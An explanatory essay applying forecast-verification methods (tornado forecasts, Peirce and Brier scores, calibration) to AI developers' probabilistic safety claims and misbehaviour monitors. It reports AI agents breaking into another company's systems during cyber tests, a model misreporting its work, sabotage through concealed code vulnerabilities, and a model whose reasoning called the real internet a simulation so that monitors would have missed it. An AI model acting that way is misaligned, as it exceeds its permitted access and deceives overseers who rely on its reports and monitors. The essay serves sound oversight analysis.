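# Judging probabilistic AI safety claims from a handful of incidents

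## What a probabilistic safety claim says

A probabilistic safety claim is a statement about how likely an AI system is to cause some harm. Developers and outside evaluators make most of these claims. Developers such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI train large general-purpose models, sell access to them and use them in-house to write code and run research. Outside evaluators, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), test the models or review what the developers have written about them. All four companies took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) inside the companies.

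*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case has four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

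*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the British nuclear industry's formal adoption of safety cases to 1965, and criticises AI researchers for borrowing the name but leaving out much of the practice. Nuclear and aerospace engineers build the case from the start of design through to decommissioning, whereas AI safety cases mostly argue, once a model exists, that tests have found nothing dangerous. The argument that an aircraft is safe to fly rests on decisions its engineers made throughout development, and only partly on the absence of crashes during testing. If this criticism is right, AI safety arguments depend unusually heavily on clean test records, so it matters how much a clean record can prove.

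A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the catastrophic risk its models pose. Anthropic released a trial version in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and began a regular series with its *Risk Report* (February 2026). It expects to issue a new report every three to six months. Unlike a safety case, which concerns one system, the February report covers all of the company's models, including those it runs only internally. The report rates the risk of each category of catastrophe in words, such as "very low but not negligible".

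### The parts of a checkable claim

A reader can check a probabilistic safety claim only if it specifies an event, a unit of exposure, a period and a probability. The event must be defined clearly enough that two observers would agree on whether it happened. Exposure is the number of opportunities for the event, counted in runs, conversations or years of use. The period sets when counting starts and stops, and the probability gives the figure to compare with the count.

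Buhl and colleagues give a sample objective that comes close to this standard. They call a risk unacceptable if a system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. This objective includes the event, the exposure (a year of deployment) and the probability. The one-year period comes from the scope of their sample safety case, which lapses once the system has improved beyond a set margin. That margin allows for a year's expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for a limited amount of further training.

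Anthropic's February rating for sabotage was "very low but not negligible". By sabotage the company means that a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes an earlier gloss on the same phrase, in which Anthropic explained that its models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. This replaces one adjective with another. A checkable version might run as follows:

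> Between 1 March 2026 and 28 February 2027, Claude Opus 4.6 agents working inside Anthropic will plant a concealed vulnerability in the company's code in fewer than 1 in 10 million runs.

The figures here are illustrative, and Anthropic has endorsed none of them. Each part had to come from outside the original sentence.

The event was the hardest part to define. Anthropic cites a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the impact it has in mind, but nobody can observe a rise in a likelihood. The translation therefore uses an event that an auditor can observe, the discovery of a concealed vulnerability. Hidden flaws in code are only one of the eight routes to sabotage that Anthropic examines, so a full translation would need several such sentences to cover the others.

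Exposure matters because a tiny rate can still produce many events. At a rate of one planted vulnerability per 10 million runs, a company with 2 million runs a year should expect one every five years, and a company with 500 million should expect fifty every year. Readers also need to know whose risk is being called "very low". Anthropic assesses both the risk its models add to that from other developers and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The added risk is harder to check because it depends on what would have happened without Anthropic.

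The word "catastrophe" covers very different events. A model liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure or $1 billion in property damage, per event or over any 12 months. Buhl and colleagues define catastrophic risk in general in terms of tens of thousands of deaths. Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning, gives existential threats as an example, and declines to adopt a statutory threshold. Two people could therefore agree that catastrophic risk is "low" while thinking of events that differ in size by a factor of several hundred.

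There is still a reasonable case for using words. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts verbal as well as numerical ratings, and that risk specialists have long warned that numbers can hide uncertainty and lend false precision. But a developer can address that worry by giving a range, which can still turn out to be wrong. Verbal ratings are also hard to combine. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe and pervasive misalignment (a model pursuing harmful aims across many situations) is "very unlikely" to be present without the company's knowledge, and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Suppose readers could reasonably take "very unlikely" to mean anything from 1% to 10%, and "somewhat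 likely" to mean 55% to 75%, which leaves a 25% to 45% chance that mitigation fails. The chance of unmitigated misalignment then lies anywhere between 0.25% and 4.5%, an eighteenfold range.

A verbal label can also stay the same while the risk it describes changes. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), Anthropic rated the risk from its new Claude Mythos Preview model as very low, but higher than for previous models.

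### Three kinds of claim

Safety claims differ greatly in how soon evidence could show them to be wrong. Some are about the rate of a frequent misbehaviour, such as a model misreporting what it has done, and others are about the rate of rare incidents, such as an agent breaking into an outside computer system. The most serious claims are about a catastrophe that could happen only once, because it would end the activity or kill the people recording incidents. The table gives an invented example of each.

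| Claim | Stated probability | Exposure in one year | Events to expect if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour rate | 3 in 100,000 conversations | 10 million conversations | 300 |
| Incident rate | 1 in 10 million runs | 2 million runs | 0.2 |
| Catastrophe probability | 1 in 10 million per year | 1 year of deployment | 0.0000001 |

A developer can build a track record on misbehaviour rates within weeks, provided that someone detects the misbehaviour. If a claim implied 300 cases and reviewers find 900, the claim was wrong, and the developer can make a more accurate one next time. A track record on incident rates grows slowly because one company may wait years for a single incident. To get enough cases, an analyst has to combine years, models or companies, and then defend the assumption that they are comparable.

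No one can build a track record of estimating the probability of a one-off catastrophe. If a hundred developers each ran a system for a hundred years at the stated risk, the expected number of events across all of them would be 0.001. People who make such estimates can still earn or lose trust through their other forecasts. That trust extends to their catastrophe estimates only to the extent that skill at predicting frequent, small failures correlates with skill at judging rare, severe ones.

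### Frequency, belief and confidence

"Probability" has two meanings in these claims. It can mean a frequency, which is a share of cases, such as 30 of the last million conversations containing the misbehaviour. It can also mean a degree of belief, which is a number for how likely a person thinks a statement is, given what they know. A degree of belief can apply to something that will happen once or never. Misbehaviour rates are frequencies. The probability that a particular model causes a catastrophe next year is a degree of belief, since nobody has a set of similar years to count. Ziosi and colleagues write that no relevant historical data exist for loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. They suggest that where data are lacking, analysts may have to turn to expert elicitation, the systematic questioning of specialists for their estimates.

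An observed frequency can also serve as a degree of belief about the next case if past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning alike enough that their order doesn't matter. If 30 of the last million conversations went wrong, and the next one comes from the same mix of users and the same model, then 3 in 100,000 is a sensible degree of belief that it will go wrong. Once the developer retrains the model, the old frequency still describes past conversations but is a weaker guide to future ones.

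An estimate also differs from confidence in the estimate. Suppose one evaluator has seen 10 failures in 10,000 runs and another has seen 1 in 1,000. Both estimate the failure rate at 0.10%, but the second has much less reason to be confident. This difference affects their estimates only when new evidence arrives. If each then sees one more run fail, the first evaluator's estimate rises to 0.11%, while the second's doubles to 0.20%.

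Verbal ratings tend to combine the central estimate of a risk with the uncertainty around it. Anthropic's February verdict on novel chemical and biological weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", is an exception. In August 2026, the company moved its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the system card (the document it publishes with each release) for two later models, Anthropic attributed its assessment to increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Readers cannot tell from this how much the company's central estimate rose and how much the range around it widened.

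Agreement on a rating has the same weakness. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a degree of belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of a rival:

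posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. The formula follows from the ordinary form of the rule, in which the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence equals its prior probability times the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Dividing this equation for one hypothesis by the same equation for the rival cancels the overall probability of the evidence.

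Suppose a developer claims that the chance of a serious incident in a given year is 2%, and a sceptic suspects that it is 20%. A reader gives the sceptic's figure a 10% chance of being right and the developer's 90%, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Then an incident happens. It was ten times as probable on the sceptic's figure as on the developer's, so the likelihood ratio is 10 and the posterior odds are 10 to 9. The reader should now give the sceptic's figure a 53% chance of being right.

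If the year had passed without an incident, the likelihood ratio would have been 80% divided by 98%, or about 0.82, and the reader's probability would have fallen from 10% to about 8%. That would count only slightly in the developer's favour, because an incident-free year was likely on either view.

People who agree on a likelihood ratio can still reach very different conclusions because they started from different priors. After the same incident, a reader who began at even odds should reach 91%, while a reader who gave the sceptic only a 1 in 100 chance of being right should reach about 9%.

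Further evidence multiplies the odds again, but it counts fully only if it is independent of the earlier evidence. This affects how much an outside review can add. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers' agreement or disagreement is evidence about the quality of Anthropic's reasoning, but its likelihood ratio for the underlying facts will usually be closer to 1 than that of a review with its own data.

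### Forecast verification

Meteorologists judge probabilities against outcomes through a discipline called forecast verification. *Forecast verification*, a reference website by and for people in the field, defines it as assessing the quality of a forecast by comparing it with what occurred. Forecasters do this to monitor their accuracy, find out what they are doing wrong and compare forecasting systems. Weather suits the method very well because a service that forecasts rain every day at 100 stations collects 36,500 pairs of forecast and outcome in a year and learns each result within a day or so. The methods also work in other fields, but they need forecasts in a suitable form. Under the site's classification, a worded outlook can be compared with outcomes by eye or by category, but the probabilistic methods need a numerical probability.

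The website also cites Allan Murphy, a pioneer of the field, who distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: it can match the forecaster's own best judgement, match what happened, or help someone make a better decision. Outcomes are direct evidence about the second. A safety rating could fail on the first if a company published a milder rating than its staff believed was accurate, and a count of incidents alone would not show this.

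AI safety differs from weather forecasting mainly because it has few serious outcomes to count and the systems keep changing. The assessments that Anthropic published between October 2025 and August 2026 covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then Opus 4.6, then Mythos Preview, and then Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". An analyst could get a longer record by pooling all these models, but *Forecast verification* warns that pooling unlike cases can hide differences in performance and bias the result towards the most common conditions, such as days with no severe weather. For AI, the most common conditions would be the many uneventful months of older, weaker models. Splitting the record by model avoids that distortion but leaves each model with a few months of use and, for the most serious harms, often no outcomes.

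## Base rates and the failure of simple accuracy

Forecast verification began with a dispute over tornado forecasts. In March 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing experimental forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. According to *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), he used a surface weather map twice a day to mark each district as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. He counted a "favourable" forecast as correct if at least one funnel cloud passed clearly within the district in that time, and an "unfavourable" forecast as correct if none appeared. The table sorts his 2,803 forecasts from March to May by what he predicted and what observers reported.

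| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right in 2,708 of 2,803 cases, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after Finley published his results, G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time. Tornadoes occurred in only 51 cases, a base rate of 1.8%. (The base rate is how often an event occurs in the class of cases under study, before considering the details of any one case.) When an event is this rare, a forecaster's accuracy mostly reflects how often the event doesn't occur.

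Finley's forecasts did contain information. If he had placed his 100 tornado forecasts at random, he could have expected about 1.8 of them (100 × 51 / 2,803) to come true. Ebert and Milne (2022) point out in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* that he got 28, just over 15 times as many. Accuracy therefore ranks a skilled forecaster below the rule of always forecasting no tornado, which requires no skill. An AI company that certified every run of its models as harmless would score even higher on accuracy, because seriously harmful runs are much rarer than tornadoes were in Finley's districts.

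### Scores for yes-or-no warnings

Gilbert and others soon proposed measures that give less credit for correctly forecasting days without tornadoes. The table defines four measures still in common use and gives the value of each for Finley's forecasts.

| Measure | Definition | Finley's result |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Hits divided by all events | 28 / 51 = 54.9% |
| False-alarm rate | False alarms divided by all non-events | 72 / 2,752 = 2.6% |
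| Threat score | Hits divided by hits, misses and false alarms together | 28 / 123 = 0.228 |
| Peirce skill score | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523 |

The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that turn out to be wrong. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, puts Finley's false-alarm ratio at 72%. Both measures count the same 72 false alarms, but the rate divides them by the 2,752 cases without a tornado, while the ratio divides them by the 100 tornado forecasts.

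Gilbert's threat score leaves out correct negatives, so a long run of quiet days cannot inflate it. Gilbert saw that the score still depended on how common the event was and counted lucky guesses as hits, so he offered a second version that subtracts the hits expected by chance from both the top and the bottom of the fraction. For Finley's forecasts, chance accounts for 1.8 hits, and the corrected score is 0.216.

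The philosopher C. S. Peirce took a different approach in November 1884. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some fraction *i* of the forecasts and that someone guessing at random had made the rest. If the guesser predicts a tornado with probability *q*, then:

hit rate = *i* + (1 − *i*) × *q*

false-alarm rate = (1 − *i*) × *q*

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives *i*, the share of forecasts credited to an infallible forecaster, with the rest credited to a guesser. Finley's record is what one would expect if the infallible forecaster had made 52% of his forecasts and the guesser, who predicted a tornado about 5% of the time, had made the other 48%. A forecaster who always or never predicts a tornado scores zero.

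### Why scores shrink as events become rarer

A forecaster who does well on common events usually does worse on rare ones. In *The extreme dependency score*, Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) examined 6,266 UK Met Office forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir, Scotland, from 1998 to 2003. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, the hit rate fell towards zero. They write that no one has documented a weather forecasting system whose hit rate levels off above zero as events become ever rarer.

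As the hit rate falls, other scores fall too. For very rare events the false-alarm rate is tiny, so the Peirce score is almost equal to the hit rate. The threat score divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, and it falls because hits decrease faster than misses or false alarms. Accuracy rises towards 100% because correct negatives far outnumber all other outcomes.

The table below illustrates this for a forecaster who issues as many warnings as there are events. It assumes the hit rate equals the base rate raised to the power 0.21, the exponent Stephenson and colleagues estimated for the Met Office forecasts. The last column is the score they proposed.

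| Base rate | Hit rate | Accuracy | Threat score | Peirce skill score | Extreme dependency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 62% | 92.3% | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 99.85% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 99.998% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

The extreme dependency score measures how quickly the hit rate falls as events become rarer. Its formula, with *p* for the base rate and *H* for the hit rate, is:

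extreme dependency score = 2 log(*p*) / log(*H* × *p*) − 1

Perfect forecasts have a hit rate of 1 and score 1. Random forecasts that predict the event as often as it occurs have a hit rate equal to the base rate and score 0. At Eskdalemuir, the Met Office forecasts settled at about 0.65, compared with about 0.35 for forecasts that assumed the next six hours would be like the last six. The older scores had made that difference hard to see for heavy rain because they approached zero for both systems.

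The extreme dependency score can stay steady even as a forecaster misses a larger share of events. In the bottom row of the table, the forecaster misses 91% of them, and anyone relying on the warnings needs to know that. The score is useful for comparing two systems on very rare events, and for judging whether a low hit rate reflects a poor system or a hard problem.

The formula also leaves out false alarms, which is a serious flaw. If Finley had predicted a tornado on all 2,803 occasions, he would have had a hit rate of 100% and a perfect extreme dependency score of 1. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledged the omission and advised forecasters to report separately how often they over-warn. Ferro and Stephenson set out this objection in *Extremal Dependence Indices* (2011) and added that the score depends on the base rate. In their example, a system with a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm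 rate of 5% scores 0.59 when the base rate is 10%. If the base rate rises to 30% and the system performs as before, the score falls to 0.34, so someone tracking it from year to year would wrongly conclude that the system had got worse.

Ferro and Stephenson's remedy was to replace the base rate in the formula with the false-alarm rate, *F*:

extremal dependence index = (log *F* − log *H*) / (log *F* + log *H*)

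In the example, this index stays at 0.67 whatever the base rate. Random forecasts score 0 no matter how often they predict the event. A symmetric version adds matching terms for misses and correct negatives, so swapping the labels "event" and "non-event" doesn't change the result.

Ferro and Stephenson recommend calculating both indices only after adjusting the warning threshold until warnings are as frequent as events, which limits the indices' use for AI. An analyst can make this adjustment to rainfall forecasts because they give an amount. Finley's tornado forecasts cannot be adjusted because he recorded only yes or no, and he issued twice as many as there were tornadoes. Operators may deliberately set a monitor for dangerous AI behaviour to raise many more alarms than there are events, so the adjusted index would describe its performance at a setting nobody uses.

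### The argument for a single score

The philosophers Ebert and Milne argue from three requirements that Peirce's skill score is the only one in the forecasting literature that is adequate for yes-or-no forecasts of rare and severe events.

A skill score must give credit only for success beyond chance, which rules out accuracy. It must also take the events as given and measure how well the forecasts matched them. Ebert and Milne explain this with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a detective follows a shopper and writes down what the shopper buys. If the list and the basket disagree, the mistake is in the list. Likewise, if a tornado forecast doesn't match what happened, the mistake is in the forecast. The share of warnings that come true takes the warnings as given, and Ebert and Milne reject it partly for that reason.

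Their last requirement is that a miss should lower the score more than a false alarm, because failing to warn of a severe event usually does more damage. The Peirce score does this whenever events are rare. In Finley's table, one more miss would lower his score by 1/51 and one more false alarm would lower it by 1/2,752, so a miss matters about 54 times as much. Ebert and Milne compare two invented sets of forecasts, each 98.8% accurate. The first has 1 miss and 5 false alarms, and the second has 5 misses and 1 false alarm. The first has a Peirce score of 0.823 and the second has 0.498. Both have the same Heidke skill score, a popular measure of improvement over chance, of 0.619.

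The argument against accuracy is persuasive, but the Peirce score weights misses against false alarms by the base rate alone, regardless of how much harm each does. A forecaster who wants the highest score should therefore warn whenever the chance of the event is above the base rate. For Finley, that means warning at anything over 1.8%. For an event with a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it means warning at a chance of 2 in 100,000. Ebert and Milne accept that their preferred score encourages more over-warning than the Heidke score does. They consider the heavier penalty for misses a merit, and say that how much over-warning is too much depends on the event and on its effect on public trust. Peirce's 1884 paper also gives a formula for the average profit per forecast, which is closer to what someone needs when deciding whether to act on a warning.

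The Peirce score is also probably not the only candidate. Ebert and Milne's list of scores omits the extreme dependency score and its successors. One successor, the symmetric extremal dependence index, gives no credit for chance and depends only on the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so it measures forecasts against events. On Ebert and Milne's invented forecasts, it is about 0.94 for the set with one miss and 0.82 for the set with five. It therefore seems to meet all three requirements, although it is less convenient because the threshold must be adjusted first. Ebert and Milne say that further debate may produce more requirements.

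### Alarms from a misbehaviour monitor

AI developers use automated monitors to search for rare misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. When the monitor detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 100,000 conversations, and a monitor catches 99% of those conversations and falsely flags 0.1% of the rest. These figures are invented and favorable to the monitor. Over 10 million conversations, the results would be as follows:

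| | Misbehaviour | No misbehaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 10,000 | 10,099 |
| No alarm | 1 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms, about 1%, are real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds of misbehaviour are 1 to 99,999. An alarm is 990 times as likely in a conversation with misbehaviour as in one without (99% divided by 0.1%), so the posterior odds are about 1 to 101. An alarm is strong evidence of misbehaviour, but misbehaviour is so rare that most alarms are still false.

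The monitor's accuracy is 99.9%, which is worse than the 99.999% that the developer would get by switching it off. Its Peirce score is 0.989, close to perfect, while its threat score is below 0.01. A developer choosing between two monitors for the same conversations can reasonably compare Peirce scores, but a reviewer checking an alarm needs to know what share of alarms are real, a figure that Ebert and Milne set aside. If each alarm took five minutes to check, reviewers would need about 840 hours to find 99 real cases. If the monitor also ends the tasks it flags, it would stop about 10,000 harmless ones too.

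The same arithmetic applies to safety claims. A company that counted every alarm as misbehaviour would report a rate of 101 per 100,000 conversations when the true rate was 1 per 100,000. An outsider who learned that a monitor had raised 10,000 alarms could make the same mistake.

To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000. Adding a second check is often easier. If a second monitor with the same error rates examined every alarm, and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, about 91% of the alarms that passed both would be real. Developers already work in stages. In one search of past transcripts, Anthropic flagged 9.2 million for a closer look and ended with four incidents.

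Independence between monitors is hard to secure, however, because a case that misleads one may mislead another. Anthropic took the incidents it had found and tested new monitors on them that read a model's written reasoning. The monitors would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning described the real internet as a simulation and the monitors accepted that description. A second monitor that relied on the same reasoning could fail in the same way. A hit rate measured on ordinary cases may therefore overstate how often monitors catch the most serious ones.

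### Choosing a reference class

In the monitor example, the base rate was given. In practice, someone has to choose a reference class, the set of cases in which to count the event, and the choice can greatly change the answer. This problem also came up in the argument over Finley. Murphy recounts that in 1887 H. A. Hazen stressed the difference between the chance of a tornado on any day of the year and the chance on one of the 50 or so "special days" when tornadoes are very likely.

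*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an AI agent broke into another company's systems in 6 of 141,006 test runs, in which the models worked without the safeguards that protect released products. Anthropic later found a seventh run among transcripts its first search had missed, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other case as serious. The table sets these counts against three reference classes, and the last column applies the imaginary monitor to each.

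| Reference class | Runs with a break-in | Size of class | Base rate | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations and runs | 7 | 10 billion (assumed) | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Agent runs of all kinds | 7 | 481 million | 1 in 69 million | 1 in 69,000 |
| Cyber tests with safeguards off | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 25 |

The top row rests on an invented total and the assumption that no break-ins happened in ordinary conversations. The middle row uses the transcripts from the wider search, a mixture of tests, training exercises and agent logs, as a stand-in for all agent runs. Even so, the base rate in the bottom row is nearly 3,000 times as high as in the middle row, though both rows describe almost the same break-ins. The same monitor would be somewhat useful on cyber tests but almost useless on everything else.

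An even narrower reference class is a single scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. These figures are highly informative about how the models behave in that situation, but they cannot serve as a base rate for cyber tests in general, because Anthropic chose the scenario after it had gone wrong.

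A base rate depends on the size of the unit as well as the kind of case. When a warning covers a larger area, the event is more likely but the warning is less useful, which Ebert and Milne call the scope problem. Likewise, the chance of a break-in can be negligible in one run but almost certain over a large company's year. Describing probabilities in words makes the problem worse. Ebert and Milne quote avalanche researchers who note that a probability of 0.01 on a single slope could count as "likely", while 0.1 across a whole region could count as "unlikely". A developer's "very low" is ambiguous in the same way unless the developer specifies whether the unit is a run, a model or a year of the company's operations.

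No reference class is correct for every purpose. Someone using a chatbot to draft letters should look at ordinary conversations. Anthropic considers the behaviour in question unlikely where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. A company about to run more cyber tests should look at earlier ones. A narrow class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer events, so its rate is less certain. It also gives the analyst more freedom to pick a flattering or alarming figure, and the best protection is to name the class before counting.

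Keeping the classes separate also prevents a false trend. Suppose break-ins occur in 1 in 23,500 cyber tests and never in other runs. If a company doubles the share of its runs that are cyber tests, its overall break-in rate doubles, even though its models are no more dangerous in either setting. Ferro and Stephenson make a similar point about weather, where a sample drawn only from winter gives a different impression of a forecaster's skill from one drawn from the whole year.

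## Reliability, resolution and sharpness

Unlike Finley's forecasts, which were each right or wrong, a forecast of 1% is neither, because it allows for either outcome. As *Forecast verification* notes, a single probabilistic forecast is hard to verify, so meteorologists judge a set of forecasts together. They look for reliability, resolution and sharpness.

Reliability, also called calibration, is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. When a reliable forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about 10% of them happen. Resolution is how much observed frequencies differ between cases that received different forecasts. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for yes-or-no events means how close they are to 0 or 1. An analyst can measure sharpness from the forecasts alone, but needs the outcomes to measure reliability and resolution.

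In a hypothetical test, three evaluators watch the same 100 runs of an AI agent. Before each run, each evaluator states the probability that the agent will misreport what it has done. It does so in 26 runs.

- Anna knows the base rate from earlier tests and says 26% every time.
- Ben says 90% for 20 of the runs and 10% for the other 80. The agent misreports in 18 of the 20 and in 8 of the 80.
- Carl sorts the runs into the same two groups as Ben but has them backwards. He says 10% for the group of 20 and 90% for the group of 80.

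Anna and Ben are both perfectly reliable, but Anna's forecasts have no resolution because they never distinguish one run from another, while Ben's separate the risky runs from the safer ones. Carl is exactly as sharp as Ben and has the same resolution, since his two groups also turn out very differently. But he is badly unreliable, because when he says 90%, the agent misreports 10% of the time. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) describes a similar forecaster who has as much information as a well-informed colleague but gets the sign of every forecast wrong. Anyone with a record of Carl's forecasts could reverse them and do as well as Ben.

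Sharpness doesn't guarantee resolution. If Ben had picked his 20 runs at random, his forecasts would have been just as sharp, but the agent would have misreported in about 26% of the runs in each group.

A forecast for a rare harm can be close to zero without being very informative. If a developer puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 for every model it releases, that figure may be right on average, but it doesn't help anyone tell a more dangerous model from a safer one. Likewise, ratings such as "very low" and "low" have resolution only if models with different ratings go on to have different rates of incidents.

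### The Brier score and Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible forecaster scores 1. (Some authors double the score or reverse its sign.)

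In 1973, Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts. The analyst first groups the cases by the forecast they received, and then calculates:

Brier score = reliability term − resolution term + uncertainty

- The reliability term is the average squared gap between each forecast and the observed frequency in its group. It measures unreliability, so lower is better.
- The resolution term is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall base rate. Higher is better.
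- Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It depends on the events and not on the forecaster.

Larger groups count for more in both averages. Ben's resolution term, for example, is 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.26)² + 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.26)², or 0.102.

| Evaluator | Reliability term | Resolution term | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (always the base rate) | 0 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
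| Ben (sharp and right) | 0 | 0.102 | 0.192 | 0.090 |
| Carl (sharp and wrong) | 0.640 | 0.102 | 0.192 | 0.730 |

Because the Brier score includes uncertainty, scores from different sets of events are not comparable. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities should expect a score close to 0.25 if those probabilities are near 50%. By contrast, someone who always forecasts zero for an event with a base rate of 1 in 100,000 scores about 0.00001, which looks excellent but takes no skill.

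The usual correction is the Brier skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the score for always stating the base rate. It is 0 for Anna, 0.53 for Ben and −2.8 for Carl.

Forecasts with a negative skill score can still be useful. Mason (2012), in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, gives the example of a forecaster who states an 80% chance of above-median rainfall in five years and a 20% chance in five others. Rainfall is above the median in three of the first five years and two of the other five. The Brier score is 0.28, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every year, because the reliability term (0.04) outweighs the resolution term (0.01). The forecasts were overconfident, but above-median rainfall was more common in the years when the forecaster gave it a higher chance. If the forecaster had said 60% and 40%, the score would have been 0.24. Similarly,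 an AI evaluator who correctly identifies which models are riskier but exaggerates the differences could score worse than someone who assigns the base rate to every model. A reader could correct for the exaggeration, but only with a record long enough to measure it.

### Why a score should be proper

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters optimise it, in expectation, by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* expects a score of:

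*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The last term is zero only if *p* equals *q*, so any departure from honesty makes the expected score worse.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. One example is the average absolute gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring. Someone who believed the probability was 26% but stated *p* would expect a score of 0.26 + 0.48*p*, so they would do best by stating zero.

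Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, found a similar fault in a score that seismologists had used in real experiments. The score treated forecasts as bets against one another, so a forecaster's result depended on the other forecasts. If the true probability of an earthquake was 0.1% and the rival forecast was 0.4%, the best strategy was to state zero.

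### As sharp as reliability allows

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration, meaning that the best forecast is the sharpest of the reliable ones.

A simulation of 10,000 outcomes supported the idea. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part, such as the current state of the atmosphere, and random noise. An ideal forecaster knew the predictable part, while a "climatological" forecaster knew only how outcomes varied in the long run. Both passed the standard check of calibration, which tests whether outcomes fall within each part of the forecast range as often as predicted. But the range that the ideal forecaster expected to contain 90% of outcomes was 3.3 units wide, compared with 4.7 for the climatological forecaster. Anyone making a decision would prefer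 the narrower range, but checking calibration alone could not show the difference.

Gneiting and colleagues offered the principle as a conjecture. According to Pohle, Alexander Tsyplakov later proved it for a strict form of calibration but doubted its practical value, because it applies only to perfectly calibrated forecasts, which are rare in practice. Pohle instead proposes reducing miscalibration and increasing resolution together, as Murphy's formula suggests. The two approaches agree for perfectly reliable forecasts, because each group's observed frequency then equals its forecast, so forecasts that vary more also have more resolution.

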